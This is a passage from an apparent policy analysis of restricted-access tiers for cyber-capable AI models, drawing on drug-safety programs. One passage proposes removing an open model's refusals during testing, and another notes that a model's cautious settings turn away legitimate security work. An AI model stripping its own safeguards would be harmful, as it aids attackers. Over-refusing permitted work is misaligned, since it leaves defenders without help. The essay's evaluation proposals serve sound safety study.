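BioPharma Dive found that 31 of the requests concerned Celgene, all for thalidomide and its two relatives. So the program with so few exposed pregnancies was also a major source of complaints about blocked competition. The FDA had not investigated these complaints, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Celgene (2017) told Congress that the proposed law was the wrong way to give competitors samples. The generic industry, which had its own interest in the outcome, sponsored a study that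 estimated such tactics cost the United States $5.4 billion a year. The Congressional Research Service cited that study.

The law already barred brand companies from using a REMS to block generics, but it provided no way to enforce this, as Shen (2019) points out in *The CREATES Act of 2019 and Lowering Drug Prices*. The CREATES Act, which Congress passed in December 2019, lets generic companies sue for samples (FDA, *Access to Product Samples*). For a drug with restricted distribution, the generic company must first get the FDA's authorization by showing that its tests will be about as safe as the brand's program. The FDA has 120 days to decide, and the brand company then has 31 days to deliver the samples (Coleman, *The CREATES Act and Covered Product Authorizations*). A brand company that delays without a legitimate reason may have to pay up to what it earned from the drug during the delay.

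The FDA has issued 60 authorizations and denied two, according to Citeline's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline*. This suggests safety was rarely a good reason to refuse, although companies with poor safety plans may not have applied.

AI developers could block competitors in the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell security products, and some security vendors seeking vetted access compete with them. Axios reported in June that vendors were rushing to add these models to their products. No public evidence shows that either company has rejected a vendor to protect its own sales, but a rejected vendor would have trouble finding out. A rule modeled on the CREATES Act would let an outside reviewer confirm that the vendor's safeguards match those of approved customers. The developer would then have to grant access or give a specific safety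 reason for refusing. The rule would need shorter deadlines, since a new model could replace the one in dispute within 151 days.

### What AI programs have measured

The main published benefit is that about 50 Glasswing partners had found 10,000 serious flaws by June, an average of roughly 200 each. The figure comes from Anthropic and does not show how many of the flaws were fixed.

Some of the benefit reached organizations without access. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, reports that large banks passed on findings to community and regional banks. Anthropic originally required partners to keep their findings within the program but later let them tell regulators, software maintainers and the public. Sharing findings reduces how much outsiders lose because of a gate, without letting them use the model.

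Many defenders were still left out. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. Glasswing had about 200 members. Even if only 200,000 needed access, the program reached about 0.1% of them. Anthropic's verification program has since opened Mythos models to more customers, but the company doesn't appear to publish how many.

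Evidence on delays comes mostly from Anthropic's targets and individual users' accounts, which don't show how long applicants typically wait. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, told Axios that Fable 5's cautious settings might turn away some legitimate security work, but she didn't estimate how much. Such work can move to other models, as it did in July when Hugging Face's responders switched to a Chinese open model.

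Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a rate of misuse by approved customers. Even if they had detected no misuse, the true rate could be too high for a dangerous tier. If a program had 5,000 customers and flawless monitoring found no misuse in a year, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 5,000, or about 1 in 1,700. If the monitoring caught only 60% of misusers, the rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 1,000. Under the break-even rule, the highest acceptable rate for a dangerous tier may be only 1 in 10,000.

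### Building a comparison group

These figures describe what happened among approved customers, but they can't show what the gate changed, because nobody knows what similar people would have done without it. Glasswing's partners included some of the world's best-funded security teams, which would have found some of the flaws with older tools. A low rate of misuse might mean that the vetting works, or that very few applicants were dangerous.

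When a developer has more qualified applicants than it can admit at once, it could draw lots to decide who goes first. After three months, it would compare how many serious flaws the admitted group and the waiting group had fixed. The difference would measure the benefit of access and what the waiting group lost by the delay. The developer should immediately admit applicants dealing with an active attack and leave them out of the draw.

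To measure false denials, the developer could take 200 rejected applications at random and have different staff investigate them thoroughly. If 150 turned out to be legitimate, about three-quarters of all rejections were probably mistakes.

Misuse is harder to study, since a developer can't responsibly give dangerous tools to suspicious applicants to see what happens. But it can experiment with milder activities. Before opening malware analysis to everyone, it could give access to a randomly chosen tenth of ordinary customers and compare confirmed misuse among customers with and without access. It should randomize by organization or verified individual, because an attacker could otherwise create new accounts until one got access. The experiment would have to be large, because at a misuse rate of 1 in 10,000, a group of 100,000 customers would contain only about ten misusers.

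### Rules for opening an activity to everyone

When a developer creates a gate, it should write down the conditions for removing it and check at least every six months whether they have been met. Gates can last for decades. Clozapine patients, for example, had to be in one registry or another from 1989 until 2025. Each activity should have its own conditions, since malware analysis may be ready for general access years before attacks on power grids are.

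#### When downloadable models can do it

A gate prevents little harm if attackers can get the same help from a model they run themselves. To test this, the developer could give its own model and the best downloadable one the same 200 unpublished tasks. Testers should remove the downloadable model's refusals, as an attacker would, and use only tools and computing power that a small criminal group could afford. If the restricted model completes 120 tasks, the developer should remove the gate for that activity if the downloadable model completes 110, but the gate is still useful if it completes only 30.

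IAPS cites an average lag of seven months between American models and Chinese ones, which include the best open models. If that lag holds, the lead Anthropic had with Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have run out in November. On June 2, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. An average lag doesn't establish when other models will gain a particular skill, and some of those companies may not release their models for download. But both estimates suggest that developers should already be running this test on the skills they restricted in the spring.

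#### When defenders have patched the known flaws

This condition suits early access, whose purpose is to let defenders fix things first. The developer should wait until organizations have installed the fixes, because a published patch can help attackers for a while by letting them work out what the flaw was. Scans of internet-facing systems can provide an estimate of how many remain exposed. A developer might release a delayed model once 90% of those systems have fixes for the most serious flaws its partners found.

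The same condition can justify removing the gate on help with exploits for particular old flaws, but not on exploit writing in general, because researchers keep finding new flaws. Patching is also slow, so a fixed release date could arrive while thousands of flaws are still unpatched.

#### When classifiers become precise enough

Anthropic has already opened one activity, looking for vulnerabilities, to everyone who uses Fable 5.1. The developer should set a passing score before testing whether a classifier is ready for another activity. The score might require the classifier to stop 99% of harmful requests, including those written by hired attackers, and to block less than 1% of honest ones. A vetted tier can supply realistic examples of honest work for the test, if customers consent to their use. A classifier may never pass for activities such as exploit writing, because honest and criminal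 requests can be identical. The gate on those activities has to stay until one of the other two conditions is met.

Whichever condition applies, the developer can follow the clozapine example and keep monitoring after it removes the gate. It should also be ready to restore the gate if misuse rises.

### The case for keeping gates

One strong argument for keeping a gate is that a downloadable model may match a hosted one on a test and still be harder to use. Running a large model requires expensive hardware and some skill, so removing the gate from the hosted version could help amateurs who would never have set up their own. The comparison with downloadable models should therefore include the time and money an unskilled attacker would need to run one.

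A record of few incidents is also a poor reason to remove a gate, because the gate may have prevented them. Few patients in the thalidomide program had exposed pregnancies, but that doesn't mean the drug would be safe without controls. The FDA had a much better reason to end the clozapine program, because it had studied whether doctors would keep testing patients' blood.

Vetting also lets investigators identify who used a tool, which they can't do with an open model. If every developer drops its restrictions as soon as one competitor carelessly releases a model, the least careful company ends up setting the rules for all of them. That is a reason to press for shared standards, but it doesn't make an ineffective gate useful, because the gate would still burden defenders every day while attackers used the competitor's model.

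The next generation of models will probably have new capabilities that need restricting, and a developer that had dismantled its vetting system would have to rebuild it. A developer can avoid this by keeping its reviewers and its list of verified customers while moving older activities out of the tier.

Whether a restriction should expire by default depends on the possible harm. Restrictions on analyzing malware or confirming vulnerabilities should expire after six months unless the developer publishes evidence for renewing them. Restrictions on attacking power grids and bank transfers, where one mistake could be catastrophic, should stay until there is good evidence that removing them is safe.
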